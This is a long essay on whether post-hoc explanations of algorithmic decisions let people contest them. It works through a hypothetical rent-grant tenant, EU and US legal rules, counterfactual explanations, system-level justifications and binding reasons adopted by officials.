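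Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers decisions that significantly affect someone and that an organisation bases on the output of certain high-risk systems. These include systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits, so a European tenant refused a rent grant could probably invoke Article 86. She could ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. This is mostly a right to usable information. The wording implies that the elements given must be the real ones, but Article 86 sets no standard of accuracy and does not require the elements to justify the result.

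In *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, Górski (2026) points out that Article 86 does not apply where other EU law already provides a right to an explanation. He concludes that it does not cover credit scoring, because the Consumer Credit Directive entitles borrowers to a clear explanation of an automated assessment, including its logic, its risks and its effect on the decision.

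Górski objects more broadly that technical explanations give people either too little information, such as only the fact that an AI system was involved, or too much, such as formulas and weights with no link to their situation. An organisation can then formally comply without telling the applicant anything useful. Like Tajouri and colleagues, he distinguishes explanation from justification, and argues that the right to an explanation should include a legal justification as well as a technical account.

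Requiring both an explanation and a justification would serve borrowers well. But Górski also calls justifiability the superior standard, and a lender that had to offer only a justification could nearly always find one. Zhou and Joachims found that this was true even for a system that sorted people by race. A borrower who received only that kind of justification would not get the information that the other European rules are meant to give her.

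### The tenant's letter under two rules

The English rule and the American credit rule would treat the tenant's letter differently. In one version of her case, removing the arrears would raise her score only to 0.41, still short of 0.50, while removing the recent move would win her the grant. The letter cites only the arrears, and she proves that she had paid them before the city decided.

Under *Ermakov*, the city could not answer that her move was the real reason. Westminster council was in the same position, with a different and possibly true reason that it had left out of its letter. Normally the court would set the refusal aside, and the city would have to consider her application again. It could then refuse her because of the move, but it would have to give that reason in the new letter, and she could then dispute it.

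The city's best argument would be that the mistake made no difference. Few authorities would have such precise evidence for this, since the tenant's corrected score of 0.41 is still too low. If *Bradbury* means looking at the process the city actually followed, and that process was to compare a score with a threshold, the argument might succeed. The tenant would then lose even though the only reason she had received was false. Hutchinson's caution about reasons that emerge during a lawsuit points the other way, because the city can rely on the corrected score only by bringing in the move. She would at least learn what had counted against her, since the city could not explain that score without telling her.

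The letter would fail sooner under the credit rule. That rule does not apply to grants, but if the tenant had asked for a loan, the lender would have had to disclose the principal reasons for refusing her. Mentioning the arrears would be accurate, because the model scored them. Leaving out the move would break the rule, because it affected the result far more. She would not have to disprove anything first, though she would need some way to find out that the move mattered.

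The lender could fix this by adding the words "recent change of address". The letter would then comply with the credit rule, and the tenant would know what had lowered her score. She would still not know why someone who has just moved should be less entitled to help with the rent, and the rule would not require anyone to tell her.

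## Can people use post-hoc explanations to contest decisions?

A tenant who learns that her recent move lowered her score can at least begin to contest the city's decision, even if nobody has told her why moving should count. How much the explanation helps depends on what she wants to dispute. She may dispute the facts, saying that she was not in arrears. She may accept the facts but object to the rule, arguing that a recent move should not count against anyone. Or she may object to the system, arguing that the city should not use this model to decide who gets help with the rent.

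In the hundred-applicant version of her case, she scores 0.20 and needs 0.50. A counterfactual letter could truthfully say that she would have scored 0.60 without the arrears, or 0.70 without the move.

### The case for telling her

Wachter and colleagues wanted counterfactual explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it, and find out what to change to get a better result next time. People can follow such an explanation without knowing statistics. Huang and Grote note that children learn to reason about what might have happened sometime between the ages of five and twelve.

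In *The Right to Explanation*, Vredenburgh (2022) bases the demand for explanations on an interest in informed self-advocacy, which is the ability to put one's interests to decision-makers, plan around their rules, and hold them to account for mistakes and unfairness. This ability matters most when people can't avoid the institutions that have power over them. In Kafka's *The Trial*, for example, Josef K. never learns what he is charged with, so he can't defend himself and could not have stayed out of trouble by obeying the rules.

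Vredenburgh's main real-life example is Kyle Behm, who applied for several low-skill jobs in 2012 and 2013. Every employer turned him down after a personality test. A friend told him he had scored "red", the lowest grade. Behm had bipolar disorder, but had received no bad reports at work since his diagnosis. His father, a retired lawyer, complained to the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission that the tests were discriminatory. Most applicants with the same score but no lawyer in the family would not have realised they had grounds to complain. Vredenburgh concludes that people need evidence that a feature mattered, and also need to know why it is supposed to matter.

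On Vredenburgh's account, people seldom need the motivating reasons behind a particular decision. When campaigners publicised how Australia's Robodebt system averaged incomes, people could correct their debt notices without knowing exactly how the system had produced them. But Vredenburgh also holds that false explanations are useless or harmful for self-advocacy. The stated rules may be simplified, but they must roughly match the rules the institution applies. A letter that names a fact with little effect on the score would not meet this requirement.

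### Disputing the facts

A counterfactual letter is most useful when it happens to name the mistaken entry. If the tenant reads that she would have received the grant had she not been in arrears, and she has already paid what she owed, she can send the city a receipt. Huang and Grote give the example of Aisha, whose bank refuses her a mortgage because its records overstate her debts relative to her income. If she learns that she would have been approved with a debt-to-income ratio below a certain figure, and knows that hers is already below it, she can tell that the bank's records are wrong.

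But suppose the tenant does owe rent, and the mistake is that a clerk recorded a corrected postcode as a new address. If her letter mentions only the arrears, she will see nothing to dispute. Huang and Grote therefore recommend showing people the data on file and asking them to check it. This would reveal either mistake to the tenant. But few people would check thousands of entries, so a counterfactual could still help by identifying one that mattered.

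A file can also be accurate and leave out something important. In another of Huang and Grote's examples, a hospital's model predicts that Yaojun, a vegan, is at high risk of chronic fatigue. It would not have predicted this if he ate meat. Vegan diets often contain little iron, and a lack of iron causes fatigue. But Yaojun has thalassemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave people with too much iron, so the pattern probably doesn't apply to him. The counterfactual shows him which pattern to question, though he needs some medical knowledge to do so. Similarly, the tenant might have moved to a cheaper flat she can afford. A recent move may be a bad sign in general, but hers makes it more likely that a grant would save her tenancy.

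In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) count both wrong entries and neglected evidence of this kind as grounds for reversing a decision by the decision-maker's own standards. Their other ground is that equally well-supported models disagree about the person. For example, if one of the two models that tied in Allegheny County would have helped a tenant and the other would not, she could ask why the county relied on the less favourable one. A counterfactual about the model in use would not reveal the disagreement. But this ground is weaker when the fund is fixed, because paying her means refusing someone else, who might have the same complaint.

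### Disputing the rule

The tenant cannot object to the rule about moves unless she knows that moves count. She would learn this from the counterfactual about her move but not from the one about her arrears. Huang and Grote discuss a job applicant, Kenji, who would have been hired either if he had one more year of experience or if he were white. A program that looks for the smallest change might report only the missing year, but Huang and Grote argue that he should still be able to base his complaint on race.

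The changes that expose an improper rule are often ones nobody can easily make, such as a change of race or age. A program meant to give useful advice will avoid those, so its advice about how to succeed next time is likely to leave out the grounds for a complaint. The city may also prefer to disclose the counterfactual that causes it the least trouble. Huang and Grote call this "explanation hacking," a term they take from Emily Sullivan and Atoosa Kasirzadeh.

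Checking one feature at a time is not enough either. An applicant might have been offered an interview if she were a white man, but not if she were a white woman or a man of her own race. With two suspect features there are three combinations of changes to check, and with ten there are 1,023. Checking them all could still miss discrimination, because changing the ethnicity on a tenant's file would make no difference if the model relied on her neighbourhood instead.

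Even when the tenant receives the right counterfactual, she doesn't know why the city counts moves against people. Vredenburgh describes employers who use credit scores as a sign of trustworthiness. A rejected applicant who knows that her credit score cost her the job probably doesn't know that the employer took it as a sign of trustworthiness, or that it may be a poor one. Similarly, the tenant is badly placed to refute the city's theory about people who move if nobody has told her what it is.

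An absurd-sounding explanation can reveal an error in a model without showing that the decision was wrong. Under the earlier model with a dip in its scores, a tenant who owes two months' rent scores 0.45 and is refused. She could learn that she would have scored only 0.30 if she had owed one month's rent. Owing less should not lower her score, so the model must contain an error, but the error might be in the score for one month. Correcting that score would leave hers at 0.45, and she would still be refused. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that this problem is general. When counterfactuals, LIME or Anchors conflict with common sense, they reveal an error somewhere near the person's case, which is not enough to overturn the decision.

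Huang and Grote set a lower standard, calling a decision contestable if the person has enough information to show a serious possibility of error and so trigger a review. The tenant with the absurd score meets that standard. If the office accepted her complaint, it would have to examine the model, though it might still refuse her the grant.

### Disputing the system

A counterfactual explanation leaves open whether the model should be used. Knowing that the tenant would have scored 0.60 without her arrears doesn't show whether the city should score tenants at all, or whether this model is good enough to do it. Huang and Grote treat these as questions about justifying the model. They think the developers and the authority must answer them, whereas a person who contests a single decision has to find the error herself.

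Some people define contestation more broadly. Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021), in *Conceptualising Contestability*, analysed 65 submissions, mostly from academics and businesses, to an Australian government consultation on AI ethics. Some submitters wanted people to be able to challenge a system's design, its training data and its effects on whole groups. Submitters also recognised that individuals would struggle to do this, since discrimination is hard to see from one case, and suggested class actions and independent oversight.

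Schmude, Yurrita and colleagues (2025), in *Two Means to an End Goal*, interviewed 14 experts on AI regulation about a French system for predicting welfare fraud. The system covers about 13 million households, and the authorities select 100,000 a year for detailed investigation. Asked what a woman flagged by the system should do, one expert replied that she "doesn't stand a chance", because the indicators were biased against people like her and she could do little to change them. The model is a logistic regression, so opacity was not the main obstacle. Several experts thought that individual complaints would achieve little until someone dealt with the policy behind the system, and some preferred collective action against patterns of decisions.

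The experts also distinguished descriptive explainability, which concerns how a system works, from normative explainability, which concerns the reasons for its decisions and its use. Counterfactuals offer only descriptive explanations. They may still lead people to ask for normative ones, but the evidence is mixed. Schmude and colleagues cite one study in which explanations alone did not prompt participants to question the decision process as a whole, and another in which counterfactuals exposed inconsistencies that led participants to challenge the system.

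### More questions, and someone to help ask them

Huang and Grote's remedy is to let decision subjects choose the counterfactuals. The tenant could ask the city to rerun her file without the arrears, then without the move, then with a different neighbourhood. She would learn from the first two runs that either change would have won her the grant. If the third left her score at 0.20, she could stop suspecting that her neighbourhood alone had made the difference. The city would find it harder to hide an awkward answer if she chose the questions.

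The number of questions would have to be limited, because someone who asked enough might reconstruct the model or infer private information about other people. Many tenants would not know which questions to ask. Huang and Grote compare them to a patient with headaches who knows everything about his habits but not which of them are relevant. They suggest giving tenants summaries of what the model generally relies on, and help from case workers who know the system and have seen earlier disputes.

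Vredenburgh also proposes providing free experts and advocates. She cites Indiana, where people who received a notice of "failure to cooperate" could no longer call a caseworker to find out which document or signature was missing after the state automated part of its welfare system. An adviser who sees many rejected applicants may also notice a pattern that none of them could see alone, which would help people challenge the system as well as individual decisions. An adviser on the housing office's own staff might be reluctant to look for the office's mistakes, so an independent one would be better for the tenant.

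According to the submissions that Lyons and colleagues analysed, people who want to contest a decision must know that it has been made and that they can challenge it. They also need an explanation and a clear route to a review. These steps often fail in practice. Lyons and colleagues cite a survey by Sarah Myers West of 519 social media users, 230 of whom had appealed against the removal of content or a similar decision. Many had trouble with the process, and users complained of missing instructions and unanswered appeals.

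### Advice that parents cannot refuse

Pamuk objects that counterfactuals help people get what they want but also give the state more power over them. A person who receives one learns what to do but not why it would work or how reliable the procedure is, so she has to take the advice on authority. She usually sees only a few of the possible counterfactuals, and whoever selects them influences how she behaves. She cannot tell whether the selection serves her interests, and Pamuk thinks she will experience this as domination.

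Some American authorities use algorithms to estimate the risk that a child will come to harm at home. Pamuk imagines a system of this kind that also lists changes parents could make to lower their score. The list might include keeping appointments or cleaning the house, but also giving up drinking, having mental-health treatment or moving. Parents who feared losing a child would have little choice but to comply, even if they could not see how a particular change would make the child safer.

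Social workers make such demands too, but Pamuk replies that parents can question a social worker and plead their case, and that a human's demands are more likely to make sense to them. When people follow an algorithm's advice, they also make its predictions more accurate, which makes the system harder to reform.

One reply is that some power to act is better than none. Parents who receive no counterfactual are still subject to the algorithm, and have to guess which factors affect its decisions. Pamuk concedes that correct counterfactuals increase what people can achieve, but answers that "empowering subjection is still subjection", referring to Arash Abizadeh's idea that people can gain real power by submitting to someone else.

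The reply shows that counterfactuals are better than telling parents nothing, but not that they give parents what the state owes them. Pamuk's objection is also much stronger when counterfactuals serve as advice than when parents use them as evidence. A mother who learns that two appointments recorded as missed raised her score, and who can prove she attended both, can contest the score without obeying anyone. If she can also demand to know why moving house would protect her child, and the agency must drop the point when it has no answer, the counterfactual gives her some control over the agency too.

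A counterfactual may not even be practical advice. "Clear your arrears and you will qualify" is little use to someone who needs the grant because she cannot pay her rent. If she borrowed the money, her new debt might lower her score. Huang and Grote point out that counterfactual explanations often ignore such connections between features.

### Do explanations help people notice mistakes?

An explanation helps people contest decisions if it makes them more likely to challenge wrong decisions specifically. Suppose tenants who receive no explanation challenge 30 per cent of correct refusals and 30 per cent of incorrect ones. If explanations reduced both rates to 20 per cent, tenants would have become more accepting of refusals but no better at finding mistakes.

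Two experiments are relevant, although both tested people who use AI advice rather than people subject to the decisions. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), 48 participants made parole decisions alone, with AI advice, and with AI advice plus a statement about its bias. The statements made their decisions fairer. The researchers simulated the statements with a random number generator, so the experiment shows how people react to such information, not whether real methods can supply it. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) found that users liked explanations and looked at them, but the explanations did not significantly change how often users accepted the AI's recommendations or how confident they felt.

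Research on decision subjects has mostly measured how fair a decision seems. *Understanding Decision Subjects' Needs and Perceptions Towards Contestable AI Systems* (Yurrita Semperena, 2025) reports a crowdsourced study in which explanations and appeal procedures both made decisions seem fairer. Interviews about a system for detecting illegal holiday lets also showed that people contest decisions with help from others, including officials and third parties.

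The largest of these studies, *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap* (Henning and Langenbach, 2024), asked 4,250 people in Germany to rate three invented decisions about an asylum seeker's transfer, a daycare place and a university application. Participants rated the fairness of the outcome and of the applicant's treatment from 1 to 7. Some saw letters signed by a human, and others saw letters stating that the decision was fully automated. The letters also differed in the reason they gave.

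| Reason in the letter | Average rise in fairness rating, compared with no reason |
|---|---|
| The decision followed the applicable regulations | 0.35 |
| The general rule | 0.41 |
| The general rule and what would have changed the result | 0.93 |
| The general rule and what caused the result | 1.02 |

People rated automated decisions as less fair than human ones, but the gap was only about 0.2 points when the letter gave individual reasons, compared with nearly half a point or more for the other letters. Even the first reason in the table, which contains no information about the case, raised the ratings. In the university case, this reason did about as well as the individual reasons when a human had signed the letter.

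No model or official had made any of these decisions, so participants were responding only to the wording and could not tell an accurate reason from an invented one. The study is good evidence that giving reasons makes decisions seem fairer, and a city might value that because people are more likely to comply with procedures they consider fair. But the decision to refuse the tenant a grant is no better justified because she feels well treated. If a false letter persuades her not to appeal by making the refusal seem fair, she could lose a grant she would have won on appeal.

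### What contestation is for

Whether an unfaithful explanation is good enough depends partly on why people should be able to contest decisions. *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI* (Metikoš and van Domselaar, 2025) examines this question for AI systems that assist judges, for example by predicting whether a defendant will reoffend.

One reason to let people contest decisions is to correct errors. An economist might value this because wrong judgments are costly, and would accept an opaque system if it saved enough money. Ronald Dworkin thought that people have a right to win when the law is on their side, even if society is worse off as a result. On either view, an unfaithful explanation is poorly suited to correcting errors, because litigants may spend their time disputing a factor that hardly affected the result.

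Contestation can also matter for its own sake, because a court respects people's dignity when it treats them as able to understand and answer an argument. If respecting dignity is the main purpose of contestation, a plausible explanation may be enough, since litigants can debate a judge's reasons for relying on the system without knowing exactly how it works. Other theorists emphasise relationships and want courts to listen to people and show that they are equal members of society. They care more that an explanation is understandable and shows concern than that it is faithful to how the system works.

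However, it is hard to see how a court respects a defendant by inviting him to argue against a reason that made no difference. If the judge would release him once he refuted it, the reason does matter to the decision, whatever the system computed. Otherwise, he is arguing at a hearing where refuting the reason can't win his release. Metikoš and van Domselaar share this concern. They favour the relational approach, but think it must also give people an effective chance to correct mistakes, so they want explanations that are faithful and specific to the case. They warn that other explanations could become "procedural sedatives" that make people feel fairly treated while the injustice continues.

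They add that litigants differ in the time, money and knowledge they can bring to a dispute. A company accused of fraud can hire lawyers and technical experts to test an explanation, but a tenant who cannot pay her rent will usually have to accept the explanation she is given.

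## What else could justify an algorithmic decision?

A tenant who cannot test the explanation in her letter might be better served by a justification that doesn't require anyone to trace her score through the model. The city could defend the whole system that produced the refusal, show that the refusal meets an accepted standard, or adopt a reason and apply it to everyone.

### Defending the system

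Pamuk lists five aspects of a decision that a government might have to justify. They are easiest to see in a British case. When the pandemic forced the government to cancel A-level exams in 2020, it used an algorithm to assign the grades, which largely decide who goes to which university. The algorithm combined each school's past grades, the teachers' ranking of their students, and past exam results in the subject. It did not use machine learning, but the same questions arise.

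| What needs justifying | Question in the A-level case |
|---|---|
| The individual result | Why did this student get a B? |
| The decision rule | Why should a school's past results limit a student's grade? |
| The target | Why try to keep grades in line with earlier years? |
| The method and its performance | How did the designers build and test the formula, and how often is it wrong? |
| The effects on society | Which schools and students gain, and which lose? |

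Counterfactual explanations cover the individual result, and publishing a model's workings covers the rule. Pamuk wants governments to concentrate on the target, the method and the social effects. One reason is that the patterns a model finds may make no sense even to its developers. If a child-protection model gives a family a high score because of the parents' shopping habits, officials may be unable to say why those habits justify the score. But people chose what the model should predict and which errors to tolerate, so they can defend those choices. Another reason is that a new model, like a new budget, benefits some people and harms others, and nobody can see who gains and who loses overall by studying one case at a time. Pamuk calls a defence of the data, model, decision rule, staff and results together a system-level justification.

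Such a defence needs a political audience as well as a legal one. Pamuk borrows the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron's distinction between forensic accountability, where someone assesses conduct against settled rules, and agent-centred accountability, where people judge those who act on their behalf and can choose the criteria. A lawyer can check whether a model breaks discrimination law, but citizens have to decide whether a lawful distribution of benefits is fair.

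Almost 40 per cent of A-level students received lower grades than they expected, and good students at large state schools lost the most. Pamuk argues that the algorithm nevertheless passed Lazar's procedural tests, because the education secretary had authorised it, it followed rules, and it did not discriminate by race, sex or any other legally protected category. People objected because it favoured private schools. Officials had explained that they wanted to limit grade inflation and preserve the usual spread of grades, so the public could see how those aims led to the results. After protests, the government let students keep their teachers' grades if they were higher. The head of the exam regulator and the most senior civil servant in the education department left their posts.

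Pamuk credits the official explanations with setting off the protests. But students could compare their grades with the ones they had expected, so many would probably have protested without the explanations. It is clearer that the explanations helped people see that the lower grades resulted from human choices.

Publishing technical information does not have the same effect. Allegheny County's Family Screening Tool scores the risk to children reported to the county by phone. The county released much of its data, described its methods and commissioned outside evaluations, but researchers still disagree about whether the tool is biased. Pamuk criticizes county officials for not defending the tool's trade-offs in a public forum that would reach the families most affected.

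Supporters of a related idea, design publicity, say an organisation should tell the public its system's goal, how it turned that goal into something measurable, and how well the system performs. It should also prove that it applies the same model to everyone. A city might say that its rent fund exists to prevent homelessness and that its model predicts who will turn to homelessness services. Critics could then point out that people who sleep on a friend's sofa may never appear in those services' records. In 2019, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues exposed a mistake of this kind in American healthcare. An algorithm used predicted medical costs as a stand-in for medical need when allocating extra help. Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same predicted costs, so the algorithm underestimated their need.

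Pamuk applies the same thinking to "Catch and Revoke", the US policy of using an AI tool to identify foreign students for visa cancellation. From a counterfactual explanation, a student might learn that she would have kept her visa if she had deleted certain phrases, which would mainly teach other students to censor themselves. A list of heavily weighted phrases might include verses from the Quran without showing why they counted. The public would learn more from how the developers defined support for terrorism, whose posts they used as examples, and how they weighed a wrongly cancelled visa against a missed sympathiser. But a student who had quoted a slogan to criticise it would still need someone to look at her post.

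### When a sound system gets one person wrong

Suppose ten students at a school take physics, and earlier classes of ten earned one A, three Bs, four Cs and two Ds. In a simplified version of the A-level algorithm, this year's class gets the same grades in order of rank. The student ranked second gets a B, even if she would have earned an A in the exam. When she complains about her grade, the regulator tells her that the system limits grade inflation and gives most students the right grade. That may be true, but it doesn't answer her complaint.

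Supporters of design publicity reply, following John Rawls, that if an institution is just and applies its rules impartially, its results are just, whatever they turn out to be. Some predictions will be wrong, because the information that would correct them does not exist, is too expensive to collect or cannot be collected without invading people's privacy. But they argue that making an exception for one person would be unfair to everyone else. Their example is a hospital that allocates a scarce treatment at random, until an official recognises the head physician's son and gives it to him.

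The son gets the treatment because of who his father is, whereas the student is in effect asking for a better rule, since the exception would apply to anyone with the same evidence. The system would fail if it raised every disappointed student's grade, but it could survive if it raised only the grades of those with good evidence. The Rawlsian reply is stronger when nobody has better evidence, as may have been true of many students once the exams could not take place.

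Pettit also allows for decisions that have no individual reason behind them. When people disagree about how to weigh the relevant considerations, he says, those considerations may support settling the matter by majority vote, by an impartial committee "or even by lot". If the city had ten grants left for twenty tenants with equally strong claims, it could easily defend a draw and tell the losers exactly why they lost. Even a lottery needs legal authority, though. French universities used to draw lots among equally good applicants for crowded courses. Tajouri and colleagues report that in 2017 France's highest administrative court found no legal basis for this.

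Unlike a lottery, a model rates each person. The tenant's low score implies that she is a worse candidate for a grant than the people who got one. She may have evidence that this is false, whereas the loser of a fair draw has no such claim to disprove. If the city responds to her evidence by defending the system, it treats a disputed claim about her as bad luck.

A system-level justification can meet the relevance and support conditions as a defence of the system. It may also meet the guidance condition more easily than a list of SHAP shares, since the official may actually have refused the tenant because he trusted the model. But it does not show that the refusal itself has support.

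Whether the city is answerable for the system depends partly on who can put pressure on it. Pettit observes that a small group with a lot to lose often has the motive and the opportunity to organise. The A-level students were a large group and received their grades at about the same time, whereas refused tenants receive separate letters and may never meet. Pamuk relies on legislatures, public hearings and the press to hold officials to account, but these don't provide an impartial ruling on one person's case. Pamuk expects courts to go on hearing claims that a decision violated someone's rights.

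Kolářová and Schmude (2026), in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, distinguish global justifications of a system from local justifications of a particular decision. They think institutions, not the people they govern, should be responsible for checking that decisions are legitimate. But they want the person affected to be able to trigger a review if an organisation calls its algorithm race-neutral and a decision looks racially biased.

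### Showing that the decision is correct

A local justification has to show why refusing this tenant was right. Supporters of what they call algorithmic justifiability argue that people who want transparency need this kind of justification instead. They accept that it may differ from the way the model reached its output. They imagine a second program that would take the model's recommendation and produce an argument for it from evidence and ethical principles. A human decision-maker would then accept or reject the argument.

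Their main example is Dave, who has late-stage cancer. Chemotherapy might give him a few more years, but would probably cause mouth ulcers and take away his appetite. His doctor is inclined to recommend it. An AI system recommends palliative care, partly because Dave belongs to a particular ethnic group. Learning that his ethnicity was a factor would not help Dave decide, and might put him off good advice. A more useful explanation would be that he comes from a culture built around food, and sees little point in living if he cannot enjoy it with his community. His doctor knew his background but overlooked its importance.

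The example is persuasive because Dave sets the standard. He knows how much food matters to him, he can reject the argument if it gets his values wrong, and he makes the final choice. The tenant has none of these advantages, because the city sets the standard for grants and decides whether she meets it.

In another of their examples, which is closer to her situation, a bank tells Sam, who is Black, that it has refused him a loan because his credit score of 680 is below 720. The bank usually refuses white applicants in similar circumstances only when their score is below about 660. Either threshold could be reasonable, but the bank cannot defend using both. Supporters of justifiability agree that this is unfair and would detect it by comparing the reasons the bank gives to different people. They argue that even a readable model would need this kind of audit.

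Such an audit could catch the bank, but it would help Sam only if the bank then had to change its decision. No one could tell from Sam's justification alone that the bank had done anything wrong. Supporters also expect experts to spot bad decisions, because they think an argument for a wrong decision must contain some mistake. But the mistake may be an omission, which is hard to spot in a single case. Zhou and Joachims found respectable reasons for opposite decisions about most of the defendants they studied.

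### Who sets the standard?

Clément Henin and Daniel Le Métayer hold that a justification must appeal to a norm outside the system, such as a law or an ethical principle. A bank might cite a regulation against lending to people whose debts are too large for their income. Tajouri and colleagues discuss this work but do not think an external norm is necessary. They think a justification succeeds when it gives the person affected reasons she can accept, and that a real exchange of arguments is the best way to find them.

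Tajouri and colleagues illustrate the difference with French university admissions. Officials defend the national admissions platform, Parcoursup, by saying that it complies with the law. Rejected applicants mostly accept that it is legal, but believe that good students deserve the course they want. For master's degrees, Tajouri and colleagues cite research in which the director of a law programme acknowledged selecting by grades, although the regulations forbid it. The official record described a rejected applicant's level as "satisfactory" and successful applicants' level as "excellent", which hid the actual basis for the choice.

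But acceptance is an unreliable test. Tajouri and colleagues themselves imagine an employer that rejects applicants from outside a wealthy neighbourhood and says it wants to support the local economy. Many people might accept that reason. An office that fitted its reasons to each listener would also soon contradict itself, for example by telling one tenant that it puts need first and another that it puts payment history first.

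The people affected could help set the standard in advance. Kolářová and Schmude describe a system for distributing donated food, whose designers let local people choose how to weigh considerations such as income and travel time. Taking part made people more willing to accept decisions that sent the food elsewhere. Applicants to a rent fund could help decide whether need should count for more than the chance of saving a tenancy, though some of them would be outvoted.

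In *Contesting Black-Box AI Decisions*, Dignum, Michael and colleagues (2025) propose a structured exchange of arguments that doesn't require looking inside the model. The city would first assert that the tenant should not get a grant. She could simply deny this, and the city would then have to give a reason, such as that people in arrears who have just moved rarely keep their homes. She could dispute the facts, by showing that a clerk had recorded a corrected postcode as a move, or offer a stronger argument, such as a rule that exempts people who move somewhere cheaper. Evidence from the records normally outweighs other arguments, but she could challenge the records too. The side that runs out of strong enough arguments loses, and the result can create obligations, for example to pay her or correct her file.

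An official who knew only the model's score would soon run out of arguments. But the organisation decides which kinds of argument to allow. Examples from Dignum and colleagues include factual errors, similar cases and values such as fairness. If the city left values off its list, the tenant could prove that she had not moved but could not argue that moving should not matter. Dignum and colleagues accept that people may contest the list itself, but someone would have to judge that dispute by a further standard.

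An earlier paper by some of the same researchers, *Contestable Black Boxes* (Aler Tubella, Theodorou and colleagues, 2020), proposes a "compliance contract" as the standard. An organisation's developers and lawyers would derive this set of precise rules from the relevant law, consulting users and regulators where possible. When someone contested a decision, the organisation would check whether its system had followed the contract, so much would depend on how the rules were drafted.

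Aler Tubella and colleagues use the example of Lufthansa, whose pricing algorithm raised fares by up to 30 per cent after a competitor went bankrupt. Germany's competition authority cleared the airline. They suggest a rule that prices for each tier of seats must stay within 30 per cent of their five-year average. That rule might permit an increase as large as the one customers complained about. If a regulator had approved the rule, proof of compliance would be enough to dismiss a complaint that the price was illegal. Passengers would therefore need a say while the airline was still writing the rule.

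### Does the city still need the model?

Once the city has a precise standard, it may not need the model. If the rule is to refuse anyone whose rent exceeds her income, a clerk or a short program can apply it. A model is more useful when the standard depends on a prediction, such as whether a grant would save a tenancy. But then the city cannot show that refusing the tenant was correct without relying on the prediction. It can defend the prediction only by citing the model's record with other people, so it is again defending the system rather than the individual decision.

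A model can also draw attention to things that people would miss, as the AI system did for Dave's doctor. A model might pick a few hundred tenants' files out of thousands for officials to assess by the standard. The officials' assessment could justify their decisions about those tenants, however the model had found them, but not the choice to pass over the others, whose files nobody had read.

Showing that a refusal meets a standard is the most direct way to satisfy the support condition. Whether it also satisfies the relevance condition depends on whether the people affected share that standard. The guidance condition is not met if a program writes the argument afterwards and the office would have refused the tenant anyway. An exchange of arguments can make the city answerable if the city has to act on the result, but it provides a fair hearing only if someone independent of the city judges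 who won.

### Adopting a reason and keeping to it

The city can make its refusal depend on the argument for it. Suppose the model gives the tenant a score of 0.20, and an explanation program suggests "recent move" as the reason. Before the city sends any letter, an official with authority over the fund has to decide whether to adopt that reason. This avoids the complaint that the city turned her away before it had a reason.

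The official first asks whether a recent move is the right kind of reason. The council set up the fund to save tenancies, so a move counts only if it affects the chance of saving one. He then searches the other applicants' files and finds thirty people who had also moved but received grants, so he must either cancel those grants or drop the reason. He needs only the files and the decisions for this search, so he can do it without understanding the model.

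An explanation that cites both arrears and a recent move would fit all ten refusals and every grant. This shows that the decisions are consistent, but the official still needs to know whether the combination is a good reason to refuse someone. Suppose he looks at a hundred grants the office made before it bought the model, and finds the following.

| Tenants who received a grant | Number | Lost their home within six months |
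|---|---|---|
| Arrears, no recent move | 50 | 10 (20%) |
| Arrears and a move that did not lower the rent | 38 | 33 (87%) |
| Arrears and a move to a cheaper home | 12 | 2 (17%) |

In these invented figures, 35 of the 50 tenants with both arrears and a recent move lost their homes despite the grant. But those who had moved somewhere cheaper did about as well as those who had not moved. The outcome seems to depend on whether the tenant could afford the new rent, and "recent move" was a crude stand-in for that. Twelve cases are not many, so the official might look for more. If he accepts the pattern, the office's reason for refusal becomes arrears and a move that did not lower the rent.

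If the tenant moved to a cheaper flat, he must now approve her grant and those of any other refused applicants in her position. If she moved somewhere more expensive, the refusal stands, and her letter can give the rule, the facts that bring her under it, and the exception for cheaper homes. She can dispute any of these. If she later proves that her rent went down, the office has to reverse its decision and can't uphold the refusal for another reason.

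The office also needs a record of what it decided. Brandes (2026) says in *Record Sufficiency* that someone with only the record and the items it cites should be able to explain a decision, see its limits, work through it again and challenge it. An official therefore has to write down the evidence, the rule and how it applied, who decided, how long the decision lasts and where to send a challenge. He also has to note what the decision does not establish and what must remain true for it to hold. In the tenant's case, he might note that the refusal is not a finding about her honesty and that it lapses if her rent falls.

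Organisations that have to give reasons often leave out the most useful part, which is why the rule applies to the case. EU law requires online platforms to explain why they restrict content or accounts. Brandes took one published statement from each of 25 platforms, had a language model grade them, and checked the grades. Eighteen of the statements had no free text explaining why the item fell under the rule. The sample is small, but a housing office could easily make the same omission by naming its rule on arrears and moves without saying what in the tenant's file met it.

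Software can check whether a record is complete and consistent, but Brandes shows that a false record can pass every such check. Finding out whether a record is true requires evidence from outside it, such as the landlord's own accounts.

A reason an official adopts in this way can meet four of the five conditions. He has checked that it is relevant and supports the refusal. It guides the refusal, because without it he would have approved the grant. The office is answerable, because it must reverse the refusal if the reason fails. To meet the fifth condition, a fair hearing, the city would need a tribunal or ombudsman outside the office.

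### What binding reasons cost

Checking reasons takes time. Tajouri and colleagues report that people who run French university programmes can receive 500 to 1,000 requests for reasons in a short period, and lack the staff to answer them properly. At half an hour each, 1,000 requests would take 500 hours, or about three months of one person's work. Aler Tubella and colleagues suggest that an organisation might check only the decisions that people contest, because checking them all could be slow and expensive. But this would not help tenants who don't realise they have grounds to complain. The office could save time by checking each reason once for everyone it applies to, as in the example, where a single inquiry into recent moves produced a rule for all ten refusals.

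The office may also lose some accuracy. Suppose a model refuses 100 of 1,000 applicants, and officials can find a reason they are willing to apply generally for 80 of them. They approve the other 20. If the model was right about 12 of those 20, the office wrongly approves 12 applicants but avoids wrongly refusing 8. It makes four more mistakes than the model, or 0.4 per cent of the 1,000 decisions. The loss could be larger with a more accurate model, or when a decision depends on images, where good reasons are harder to put into words. A city might accept this loss for rent grants, while a hospital that uses a model to read scans might not.

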